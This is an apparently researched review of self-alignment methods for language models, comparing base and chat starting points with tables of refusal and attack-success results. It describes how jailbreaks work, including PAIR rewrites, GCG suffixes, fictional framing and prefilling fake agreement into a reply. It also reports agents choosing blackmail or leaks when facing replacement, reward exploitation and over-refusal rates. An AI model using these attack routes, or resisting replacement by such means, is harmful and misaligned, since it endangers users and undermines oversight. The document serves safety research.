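Picking the better of two answers seemed to depend less on RLHF. Bai and colleagues tested pretrained models on 438 multiple-choice comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The larger models did much better when they reasoned before answering. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters could compete with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

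Crowdworkers judged the finished models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models Anthropic had trained with human labels for harm. This is a strong result for self-judgement, but the raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favors a method designed to avoid evasion. The scores also measure which answers people preferred in conversation, so they don't give an attack success rate.

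The method also relied on people. Crowdworkers wrote the harmful prompts during earlier red-teaming, and human comparisons helped train both the helpful starting model and the helpfulness half of the final reward model.

### Models that judge themselves

Self-Rewarding Language Models does without a separate reward model. Yuan and colleagues taught Llama 2 70B to judge answers as well as write them during the initial SFT on Open Assistant data. Many Open Assistant prompts have several human-ranked answers, so the team had a fine-tuned model explain and score each answer, and kept its judgements when they matched the human ranking. This produced 1,630 training examples.

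In each round, the model writes four answers to a prompt and scores each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair for DPO, with the highest as the preferred answer and the lowest as the rejected one. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

GPT-4 preferred the model from the first DPO round to its predecessor on 55.5% of test prompts, preferred the predecessor on 11.7%, and rated the rest as ties. The second-round model beat the first-round model on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. The model also became better at judging responses. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off eventually, but three models are too few to show where.

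Maths and logical reasoning didn't improve, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. The judge awards points for covering the whole question, which could push the model towards longer answers. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates that aren't corrected for length, so some of the gain may reflect length instead of quality. None of the tests measured safety.

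DICE, a method from 2024, gets its judge from preference training that has already happened. DPO makes preferred answers more likely than they were under the reference model, so the size of the change can serve as a score:

$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In the theory behind DPO, this score equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. DICE samples new answers from a model trained with DPO, ranks them by this score and uses the ranking for another round of DPO.

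Suppose β is 0.1 and the earlier training made a polite refusal 20 times as likely as before and a harmful answer one-tenth as likely. The refusal scores about 0.30 and the harmful answer about −0.23, so the next round favours the refusal again. This scoring doesn't require anyone to write a rubric or prompt the model to judge the responses.

A base model can't score its own answers this way because it has had no preference training, so there is no change to measure and every answer scores zero. The score therefore comes entirely from the aligned model's earlier training and carries over its mistakes. If the earlier raters preferred long answers, the score will tend to favour them too. If the earlier training barely changed how the model responds to disguised harmful requests, the score will barely separate safe responses to them from unsafe ones.

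### Reasoning models that apply written rules

Newer methods begin with models that can reason at length about a rule before answering. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* starts with Qwen3 reasoning models and a small set of prompts labelled harmful or benign. The model writes a guideline for telling them apart, tests it on similar prompts that it generates, and revises it after reading its mistakes. It keeps the version with the highest average of two rates, the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of benign prompts answered. SFT and DPO then train the model to behave the same way without the guideline.

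The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, and HarmBench is another set of harmful requests. In the adaptive attack, a search program rewrites each request to suit the model under attack.

| Qwen3-8B | Harmful WildJailbreak prompts handled safely | Benign WildJailbreak prompts not refused | HarmBench attack success | Adaptive attack success |
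|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6% | 96.7% | 63% | 76% |
| With the guideline in its prompt | 95.7% | 96.2% | – | – |
| After SFT, no guideline | 90.0% | 83.3% | 41% | 51% |
| After SFT and DPO, no guideline | 87.6% | 84.3% | 41% | 46% |

The original model was already aligned in the ordinary sense, but it handled fewer than half of the disguised requests safely. Adding its own guideline to the prompt made it much safer, with almost no increase in over-refusal. Training the guideline into the model kept most of the safety gain, but the model refused about one in six of the harmless look-alikes. Roughly half of the adaptive attacks still worked.

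The model's size affected how well it could write rules. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.776 on the combined measure with its own guideline and 0.928 with the one that the 8-billion-parameter model had written. It could apply a good rule but not reliably write one. (Its own guideline treated a fictional setting as a reason to answer, which is the sort of disguise that attackers use.)

The researchers also applied two versions of Dromedary's SELF-ALIGN method to the same Qwen3 models. Both made almost no difference, and the 8-billion-parameter model's combined score was 0.726 before and after SFT. This may be because the models had already learned the general principles that SELF-ALIGN uses, but the researchers also had less reason to tune a rival method carefully than their own.

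Developers now often train models to follow a written specification or constitution. SIGMA notes that this training usually depends on a stronger model or carefully chosen prompts, and its method uses a single model with neither. The paper calls Qwen 3.6-27B its "base model", but that model had already been post-trained. The method requires this because the model must be able to design tasks and judge answers.

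The model writes pairs of dilemmas that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. It then writes a marking scheme for each dilemma and checks that the scheme agrees with the specification and that its own sampled answers don't all pass. This produced 14,274 prompts. For SFT, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt with the specification in its context, and is trained on the best one that fully complies. A reinforcement learning version multiplies the score from the marking scheme by the score for following the specification, so an answer must score well on both.

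Training used only single exchanges, but two of the main tests give the model longer tasks with tools or email. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful requests, and Agentic Misalignment measures how often an email agent resorts to blackmail, leaks or lethal choices when it faces replacement. Lower scores are better on every test in the table except GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

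| Test | Original model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Power-seeking and similar goals | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

This is good evidence that a model can use its own judgement to become safer, and the over-refusal rate shows that it didn't do so by refusing everything. But the improvement was uneven. AgentHarm, which is closest to ordinary misuse, fell by about a third, while Agentic Misalignment fell by 95%. Each version trained for only one pass over the data, so the experiment doesn't test whether the gains would continue or reverse over several rounds.

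### What an aligned start supplies and hides

The methods differ in what they take from an aligned model and in who judges harm.

| Method | Weights at the start of training | Who writes the answers | Who judges harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weekly RLHF | Context-distilled model, afresh each round | Latest RLHF models | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Llama 2-Chat | Apparently the base model, afresh for each version | Latest chat model | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
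| Constitutional AI | Pretrained model | Helpful RLHF model, at first | A model applying written principles |
| Self-Rewarding | Base model after SFT, then the latest weights | Latest model | No one |
| DICE | Model after preference training | Same model | The model's earlier preference training, where it covered harm |
| Self-guided guidelines | Qwen3 reasoning model | Same model | The model, guided by labelled prompts |
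| SIGMA | Post-trained Qwen 3.6-27B | Same model | The model, applying a written specification |

For the first three methods, base and aligned starting points differ partly in the data. These methods start from weights at or near a base model, but their training depends on answers from a model that can already chat. A base-model loop such as I-SHEEP has no such good answers early on, even when it restarts from the same kind of weights.

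An aligned model also supplies safe answers. When Meta collected safety comparisons, its annotators deliberately tried to get unsafe answers from the model, yet at least one of the two answers was safe in 65% of comparisons. A base model that rarely refuses would produce far fewer safe answers for its judge to choose from.

Methods that start from an aligned model also depend on earlier human work, so counting only the labels added in the latest stage understates how much they need. SIGMA's only stated inputs are a specification and some high-level prompts, but it starts from Qwen 3.6-27B, which had already been fully post-trained, and the SIGMA researchers adapted part of the specification from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Self-Rewarding reports a small set of human examples, but the model that wrote its new prompts, Llama 2-Chat 70B, had been trained on over a million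 human comparisons.

Human preferences can also pass on errors. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had produced around 80% of Anthropic's comparison data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, so a model could learn to invent links. Later training rounds can spread such habits to other models. Meta, for example, trained its smaller chat models on answers selected from the 70-billion-parameter version.

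Self-judgement doesn't necessarily remove inherited faults. In a pilot for SIGMA, the model answered a sample of simpler prompts with the specification in view, and its own judge passed every answer, so the scores gave training no signal to learn from. When reinforcement learning on SIGMA's tasks used only the specification score, the model became more willing to carry out harmful requests, and its AgentHarm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7. It improved on that test only when its judge also had a detailed marking scheme for each dilemma.

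## Experiments that compare the safety of the two starting points

A fair test of the starting point would apply the same self-alignment procedure to a base model and to the chat model built from it, then compare how safely the resulting models behave. Most of the relevant experiments had other aims, so they cover only part of this design.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two runs should share a base model, because pretraining can affect how harmless a model is. LLaMA-2's base model, for example, matched the finished Dromedary's harmlessness score without any alignment training.

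Even when both starting points share a base model, their safety is hard to compare if a company trained the chat version on undisclosed data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that several official chat models differed greatly in how often they refused. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Because the developers hadn't published their alignment data or methods, the researchers couldn't trace these differences to a cause and ran their main experiments on base models instead. An official chat model may follow instructions well but have had very little safety training.

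Matching the training data is harder in self-alignment than in ordinary training because each model writes its own. Given the same prompts, a chat model will usually write more refusals than a base model, and that difference is part of what the experiment should measure. Researchers can instead match the prompts, the written principles, the judge's instructions, the number of sampled answers and the length of training. They could then train each model on the other's answers. If the base model became as safe as the chat model after training on the chat model's answers, the starting point would matter mainly because it affects which answers are used for training.

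Matching compute raises a similar problem, since the chat model has already had extra training. If both models receive the same amount of self-alignment, the experiment shows which one a developer should start from when both are available, but not whether self-alignment can replace conventional safety training. To test that, researchers would have to compare a self-aligned base model with a chat model trained conventionally on a similar budget.

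The finished models should be tested on direct harmful requests, adversarial versions of those requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and ordinary tasks. Leaving out the adversarial prompts can hide almost all of the risk. In the *AlphaAlign* experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an official chat model, gave harmful answers to 0.96% of 520 direct requests. When an attacking model rewrote requests from the same set using a method called PAIR, the rate was 67.7%. The harmless requests and ordinary tasks test for over-refusal and lost usefulness.

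*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) isolates the effect of the safety training method by comparing two models with the same architecture, pretraining data, general post-training recipe and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests, while the other learned "safe completion", which focuses on whether the output itself is safe. The paper also compares o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two released OpenAI models that were trained with these methods but differ in architecture, data and overall ability. The two comparisons produced generally similar results, but only the matched pair gives good reason to attribute the differences to the safety training. A comparison of starting points could follow the same approach and change only the initial weights.

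SOFT comes close to this design because its researchers started with both LLaMA-2-7B and an aligned version of it. The aligned version stayed more harmless, but only on a short multiple-choice test. When testing LANCE, Wang and colleagues also ran Liang and colleagues' I-SHEEP method on Qwen2-7B and its chat version, but they didn't use a safety benchmark. ALMA and Llama 3 8B Instruct would be another good pair to compare, but ALMA's evaluation didn't cover safety.

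### AlphaAlign-Zero and an official chat model

AlphaAlign-Zero, from July 2025, is a more direct attempt to make a base model safe. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B and compared the result with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the official chat model of the same size and series.

They placed each prompt in a template that tells the model to assess the question's safety before answering, and to put the assessment and the answer in separate marked sections. If the model finds the question unsafe, the template tells it to reply "Sorry, I can't comply". A program then scores the output *o*, which contains the answer *y*, with the rule

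$$R(x,o)=\begin{cases} r_f\,V_f(o)+r_a\,V_r(y) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful},\\ r_f\,V_f(o)-r_a\,V_r(y) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless}.\end{cases}$$

Here *V_f* is 1 if the output has the right format, *V_r* is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and *r_f* and *r_a* are weights. Suppose both weights are 1 and the format is correct. Refusing a harmful request then earns 2 points, and answering it earns 1. Refusing a harmless request earns 0 points, and answering it earns 1. The program doesn't score the safety assessment, but an accurate assessment helps the model choose the answer that earns more.

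The researchers report that AlphaAlign-Zero was significantly safer than the official chat model and that it improved substantially in fewer than 200 training steps. It recognised harmful content early in training, and its over-refusal rate kept falling, so it wasn't simply refusing more of everything. One PAIR attack used a dystopian story about a scientist to request a virus that would cause ecological damage. The chat model complied, while AlphaAlign-Zero called the idea dangerous and refused.

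This is encouraging evidence that training can quickly make a small base model refuse disguised requests. It is much weaker evidence for self-alignment, because the model generated the answers but didn't judge them.

*AlphaAlign* used labels attached to the prompts to determine which were harmful. Its training data includes 3,000 harmful requests and 3,000 prompts from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, all labelled harmless. XSTest supplied more of both kinds. The researchers warn that wrong labels could severely weaken a model's defences and even encourage harmful behaviour. So the base model may already have been able to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but the labels determined which kind it learned to refuse.

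Half of the harmful requests were versions rewritten with linguistic and contextual tricks, so the model was trained on requests somewhat like the attacks in the tests.

A raw base model might rarely refuse requests, but the template gives it the exact words for refusing. The researchers say the template makes correct responses more likely at the start of training, so the reward has more good examples to reinforce. To see how much training added beyond the template's own effect, we would need the attack success rate of the untrained base model with the same template.

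A fair comparison would give the official chat model the same prompt template as AlphaAlign-Zero. The researchers graded only the final answer of models that reason about safety first, but the complete output of other models, which suggests that they tested the chat model without the template. Some of AlphaAlign-Zero's advantage could therefore come from its prompt. Qwen's pretraining may also have included instruction data, which would make its base model unusually easy to train this way.

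The refusal check is a program that looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I am not". It would count a helpful reply that begins "I am not a doctor, but" as a refusal, and a careful warning without any of the phrases as compliance. It also doesn't measure quality, so a useless answer to a harmless question gets full marks if it has the right format and avoids the phrases. The safety tests applied the same check before passing answers to a separate safety classifier, so training could improve the test scores partly by teaching the model to use the expected phrases.

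AlphaAlign-Zero is also a single experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, and the official chat model was a weak baseline. The table shows the effect of further safety training on the chat model. It does not include results for AlphaAlign-Zero.

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Direct requests (AdvBench) | Jailbreaks (WildGuardTest) | PAIR attack | GCG attack | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
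| Original chat model | 0.96% | 31.6% | 67.7% | 49.0% | 88.9% |
| After SFT on plain refusals | 0.38% | 18.5% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| After SFT on safety reasoning | 0.38% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 74.9% |
| After full AlphaAlign training | 0.0% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |

The first four columns of figures are attack success rates. GCG attacks add an automatically generated string to the end of a request. Even ordinary SFT on refusals cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 68% to 12%. A base model could therefore be safer than the original chat model and still be much less safe than a chat model with a little more training.

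We can't compare AlphaAlign-Zero directly with the last row either, because full AlphaAlign adds a reward for helpful answers. The researchers also did a training run without that reward, apparently on a chat model. Comparing that run with AlphaAlign-Zero on the same tests would nearly isolate the effect of the starting point, but the researchers used the run only to study the reward. They found that the reward was crucial for preserving the model's general abilities. AlphaAlign-Zero was trained without it, so learning to refuse may have made the model somewhat less useful.

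### Self-generated labels compared with human labels

AlphaAlign-Zero needed outside labels to define harm. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested whether a pretrained model can supply the labels itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that fit together according to the model. If *D* is a dataset in which each example *x_i* has a label *y_i*, the method tries to maximise

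$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D).$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second term, *I*(*D*), counts contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and also B better than A. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. Two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same opposing comparisons between cheating on a software test and writing correct code. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless avoids contradictions and produces labels that the model can predict from one another. The opposite labels would also avoid contradictions, but a pretrained model assigns them lower probability because of what it has learned about harm. AlphaAlign-Zero needed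 outside labels to determine which of the two opposite labelings was right.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it labels or relabels an example, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad set of labels. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

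The table shows how accurately Llama 3 models classified new examples after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

| Source of training labels | Maths solutions | TruthfulQA | Alpaca preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct benchmark labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

The Alpaca task is the closest to a test of safety. The model sees two answers and decides which is more helpful and harmless, and its choice is correct if it matches the majority view of four people. With a direct prompt, the Llama 3 base model did no better than guessing. Labels that the same base model produced through ICM worked better than labels from GPT-4o, an aligned model. A base model may therefore be a better judge than its answers to direct prompts suggest, which weakens one of the main arguments for starting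 with an aligned model. But the task combines helpfulness with harmlessness, and the paper's example is a request for a sudoku puzzle, so a score of 68% is weak evidence of how well the model recognises harm.

Wen and colleagues then used a more scalable version of ICM to train an assistant. A pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of outputs by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and ran 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning against it. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

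The two assistants scored about the same on average when they answered prompts from RewardBench. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and coding. This is a promising safety result for a model's own judgement, but the scores are ratings from the reward model used for Claude 4 Opus. They don't measure how often either assistant gave in to an attack or refused a harmless request.

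Wen and colleagues found that the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the self-labelled one, yet the two produced equally good assistants. They suspect that the human labels were better for maths and code, where there are clear right answers. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, the self-labelled reward model was slightly better.

Both assistants were based on Claude 4 Sonnet, so the experiment compared sources of labels rather than starting points. ICM replaced the human judge, but people or aligned models may have written some of the outputs it labeled, which came from Anthropic's production data. The assistant trained on ICM's labels therefore might not strictly count as aligned from scratch.

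To show the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining would connect that preference with good poetry. Parts of a safety policy could also be impossible to infer from pretraining. A pretrained model can probably infer that bomb instructions are harmful, but not how much detail a particular developer wants to allow in an answer about toxic chemicals. Wen and colleagues propose using ICM with a written constitution, with people still checking that the model interprets it as intended.

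*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that such methods work because pretraining already contains the signal that supervised labels would provide. In this theory, self-improvement succeeds when the model's initial predictions closely approximate the process that produced the data, and a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice. Whether this helps safety depends on which process we want to approximate. People online both answer dangerous questions and condemn them, so a model that accurately predicts what people write doesn't necessarily predict what an assistant should do.

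### Reasoning training without safety training

Another way to train a base model without human demonstrations is to reward correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that the company DeepSeek built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Programs rewarded it for correct answers to maths, coding and logic problems and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The reward did not take harm into account. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

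R1 went through more stages. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of conversational examples, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, followed by supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning and general data. The last stage of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

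The extra stages made R1 only slightly better at maths than R1-Zero, but a much better assistant. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. On IFEval, it scored 83.3% to R1-Zero's 46.6%, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 its win rate was 87.6% compared with 24.7%. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out an ability in a base model without making it a good assistant. DeepSeek's main safety comparisons cover R1 and V3, its ordinary chat model, but not R1-Zero. R1-Zero might comply with many harmful requests, since its training rewarded solving problems and never rewarded refusing, but that would need testing.

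Comparing the safety of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 wouldn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because both models began from the same base weights. Any difference in safety would reflect everything DeepSeek added for R1, including the conversational examples, the general data and the safety rewards.

R1-Zero's success in maths may not carry over to safety. A program can check a maths answer, but the DeepSeek researchers say a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. When a model supplies the reward, the model being trained can learn to exploit it. The researchers used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more training on model-based rewards could lead to such exploitation. AlphaAlign-Zero avoids a model-based reward by treating safety as a yes-or-no check, so its result depends heavily on the labels and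 the list of phrases.

DeepSeek also compared R1 with V3, which it trained from the same base model using SFT and reinforcement learning. The test had 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the figures below are for the models without DeepSeek's external safety filter.

| Type of question | Unsafe answers, V3 | Unsafe answers, R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% |
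| Illegal activity | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Harmful behaviour | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| All questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |

R1 was clearly less safe on illegal activity and harmful behaviour, and about the same on discrimination. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. The paper suggests that reasoning training may reduce safety, but notes that R1 hadn't had extensive safety training. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because V3 and R1 differ in both respects.

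Safety scores also depended heavily on whether the model's reasoning was graded. On HarmBench, R1 without the filter was safe on 58% of prompts when DeepSeek hid the model's reasoning, but on only 35% when the reasoning counted as part of the response. A model can write something harmful in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, which AlphaAlign-Zero's tests would have missed because they covered only the final answer.

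DeepSeek says that R1 did badly on HarmBench's intellectual property questions, such as requests for song lyrics, and well in other categories. But *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Robust Intelligence (part of Cisco) and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 blocked none of 50 HarmBench prompts. Those prompts may have covered a different mix of topics from DeepSeek's test, and the testers may have graded the answers differently. We should be wary of comparing attack success rates from separate studies, even when they use the same benchmark.

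*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* argues that training a model to reason using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can maintain its safety guardrails. The training objective includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could help preserve a chat model's refusals but would do little for a base model. R1-Zero's penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model, from which the penalty is measured, with the latest version. Under those settings, even a safe starting model would have had less and less influence as training continued.

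### A survey of 32 open models

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of harmful prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, covering 56 techniques in all. They also added text that imitates the start of a model's reasoning, such as a plan to fulfil the harmful request. A safety classifier judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted. A reasoning model's response counted as safe only if both its reasoning and its final answer were safe.

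Li and colleagues ranked the models by taking each model's worst result across the different kinds of added text on each of the five sets of prompts, then averaging those five results. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest, followed by Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The most vulnerable families were Seed-OSS, Mistral-v0.3 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

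Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and training matter more for safety than size or architecture. They suggest that reasoning lets a model reconsider an unsafe answer before giving it. The three safest models can all reason at length. But so can R1, which was less safe than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests. Reasoning might help mainly when a company has also trained the model to use it for safety.

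The survey can't isolate the effect of the starting point because Li and colleagues compared finished models instead of training runs they controlled. The models differ in pretraining data, size, age and the effort their developers put into safety. For example, a Mistral model from December 2025 had a 40.2% lower attack success rate than one from September 2023, but it was also twice as large and had a different training history. Age alone doesn't explain the ranking, since three models from 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is more than a year older.

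A comparison of starting points could still use one of the survey's attacks. Adding the imitation reasoning to the end of the user's prompt changed attack success only slightly. Putting it at the start of the model's reply raised attack success 3.4 times on average, and from 0.6% to 96.5% for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. This placement makes the assistant appear to have already agreed to help, and the model continues from there, much as a base model continues a document. A chat model that refuses almost every ordinary request may therefore have less safety to pass on than its refusal rate suggests.

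The distilled R1 models show most clearly why it matters how the starting weights were trained. Li and colleagues report that these models were consistently less safe than the models they call their "base models", and they warn that distillation and other post-training may weaken safety. If a distilled model began as a chat model, training on R1's outputs may have eroded its earlier safety training. A raw base model would have had no such training to lose, so its weaknesses after distillation may reflect what it did not learn from R1's outputs.

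## What base models already contain before alignment

How safe a base model can become through self-alignment depends partly on what it learned in pretraining. If it learned which requests an assistant should refuse, self-alignment mainly has to get it to refuse them. If not, that information has to come from labels, written principles or example answers.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

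Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a strong base model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 prompts and answers to test the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human raters judged the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 on 65% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as GPT-4 on 43%.

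Those comparisons mostly measure helpfulness. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive prompts in the test set, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when the user only implied a harmful purpose. We would need to test a version trained without those 13 examples to find out how much the model learned from them.

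Critics have mostly attacked the claim about abilities. In the experiments for *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), training on about 100 examples fixed most of the models' style and formatting errors. Their answers then looked like an aligned model's but were still wrong, and their reasoning kept improving with more data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces part of the dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Some supporters point to how few examples alignment needs, others to how few weights it changes, and others to how much prompting can do alone. These may be separate claims, so a critic could refute one without refuting the others.

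Refusing harmful requests involves both format and judgement. A model can learn the wording of a refusal from a few examples, but noticing a request's hidden purpose takes some reasoning. LIMA's failures are consistent with this distinction, although it was tested on only ten malicious prompts.

### Aligning a base model with a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of alignment token by token. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

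The base model ranked the aligned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the other tokens set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", and some were words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models differed most at the start of an answer and agreed more as it went on. Lin and colleagues found similar results with two other pairs of models, and took the results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

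These averages make the models look more alike on safety than they are, because at every position the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. Once the chat model has written "I cannot", the base model only has to predict the rest of the refusal, though it might never have started one itself. A single early token can decide whether the answer is safe, so two models can agree on 92% of tokens and still differ in whether their own answers are safe.

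Lin and colleagues then tried to align base models with a prompt alone, using a method they call URIAL. The prompt has a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from Llama 2-Chat's. It normally also has three example questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. The questions are about renewable energy, how to interrogate a suspect without violating his rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In the last answer, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

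GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, and ChatGPT scored answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety, both from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Same, with a fixed set of plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Same, with examples chosen to resemble each prompt | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Same, with URIAL (three examples) | 4.22 | 4.29 |
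| Same, with URIAL (eight examples) | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B base, simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Same, with URIAL (one example) | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The third row is the most informative for self-alignment. Well-chosen examples made the 7B base model almost as helpful as the chat model but barely any safer. Its safety score rose above 4 only when the prompt included an instruction to be harmless and a demonstration of how. The 70B base model started out more helpful than the 7B one but no safer.

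The larger model needed very little help, though. Its prompt contained only the example about renewable energy, so its safety score of 4.88 must have come largely from the description of the assistant. A strong base model can evidently write safe answers when told to, and Dromedary's training data depended on the same ability.

The safety scores are averages from an automatic grader, and we can't convert them into attack success rates. The harmful prompts weren't attacks designed for these models. Lin and colleagues covered over-refusal only through individual cases, such as one in which Llama-2-70B-Chat declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

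### Refusals in base models

Base models also refuse some harmful requests without any such instructions. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The prompts used short templates that marked one turn as the user's and the next as the assistant's. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

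Later tests found a wide range of refusal rates in base models. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports rates of 15% to 48%. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) used 200 plain harmful requests and reports rates of 29.5% for a Ministral base model, 47.5% for a LLaMA one and 97.5% for a Qwen one. If a company aligned that Qwen model from scratch and reported a high refusal rate, most of that rate would have been present before alignment.

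The rates also depend on the prompt. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a simple template and 100% with a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant. Many of these were "incompetent refusals", in which the model replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Even the word "assistant" may matter, since another commenter pointed out that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman".

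*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measures harmful answers rather than refusals, using GPT-4 to judge responses to 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them as a base model and to none as a chat model. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. The gap is therefore large even on direct requests, and attacks would probably lower the base models' refusal rates further.

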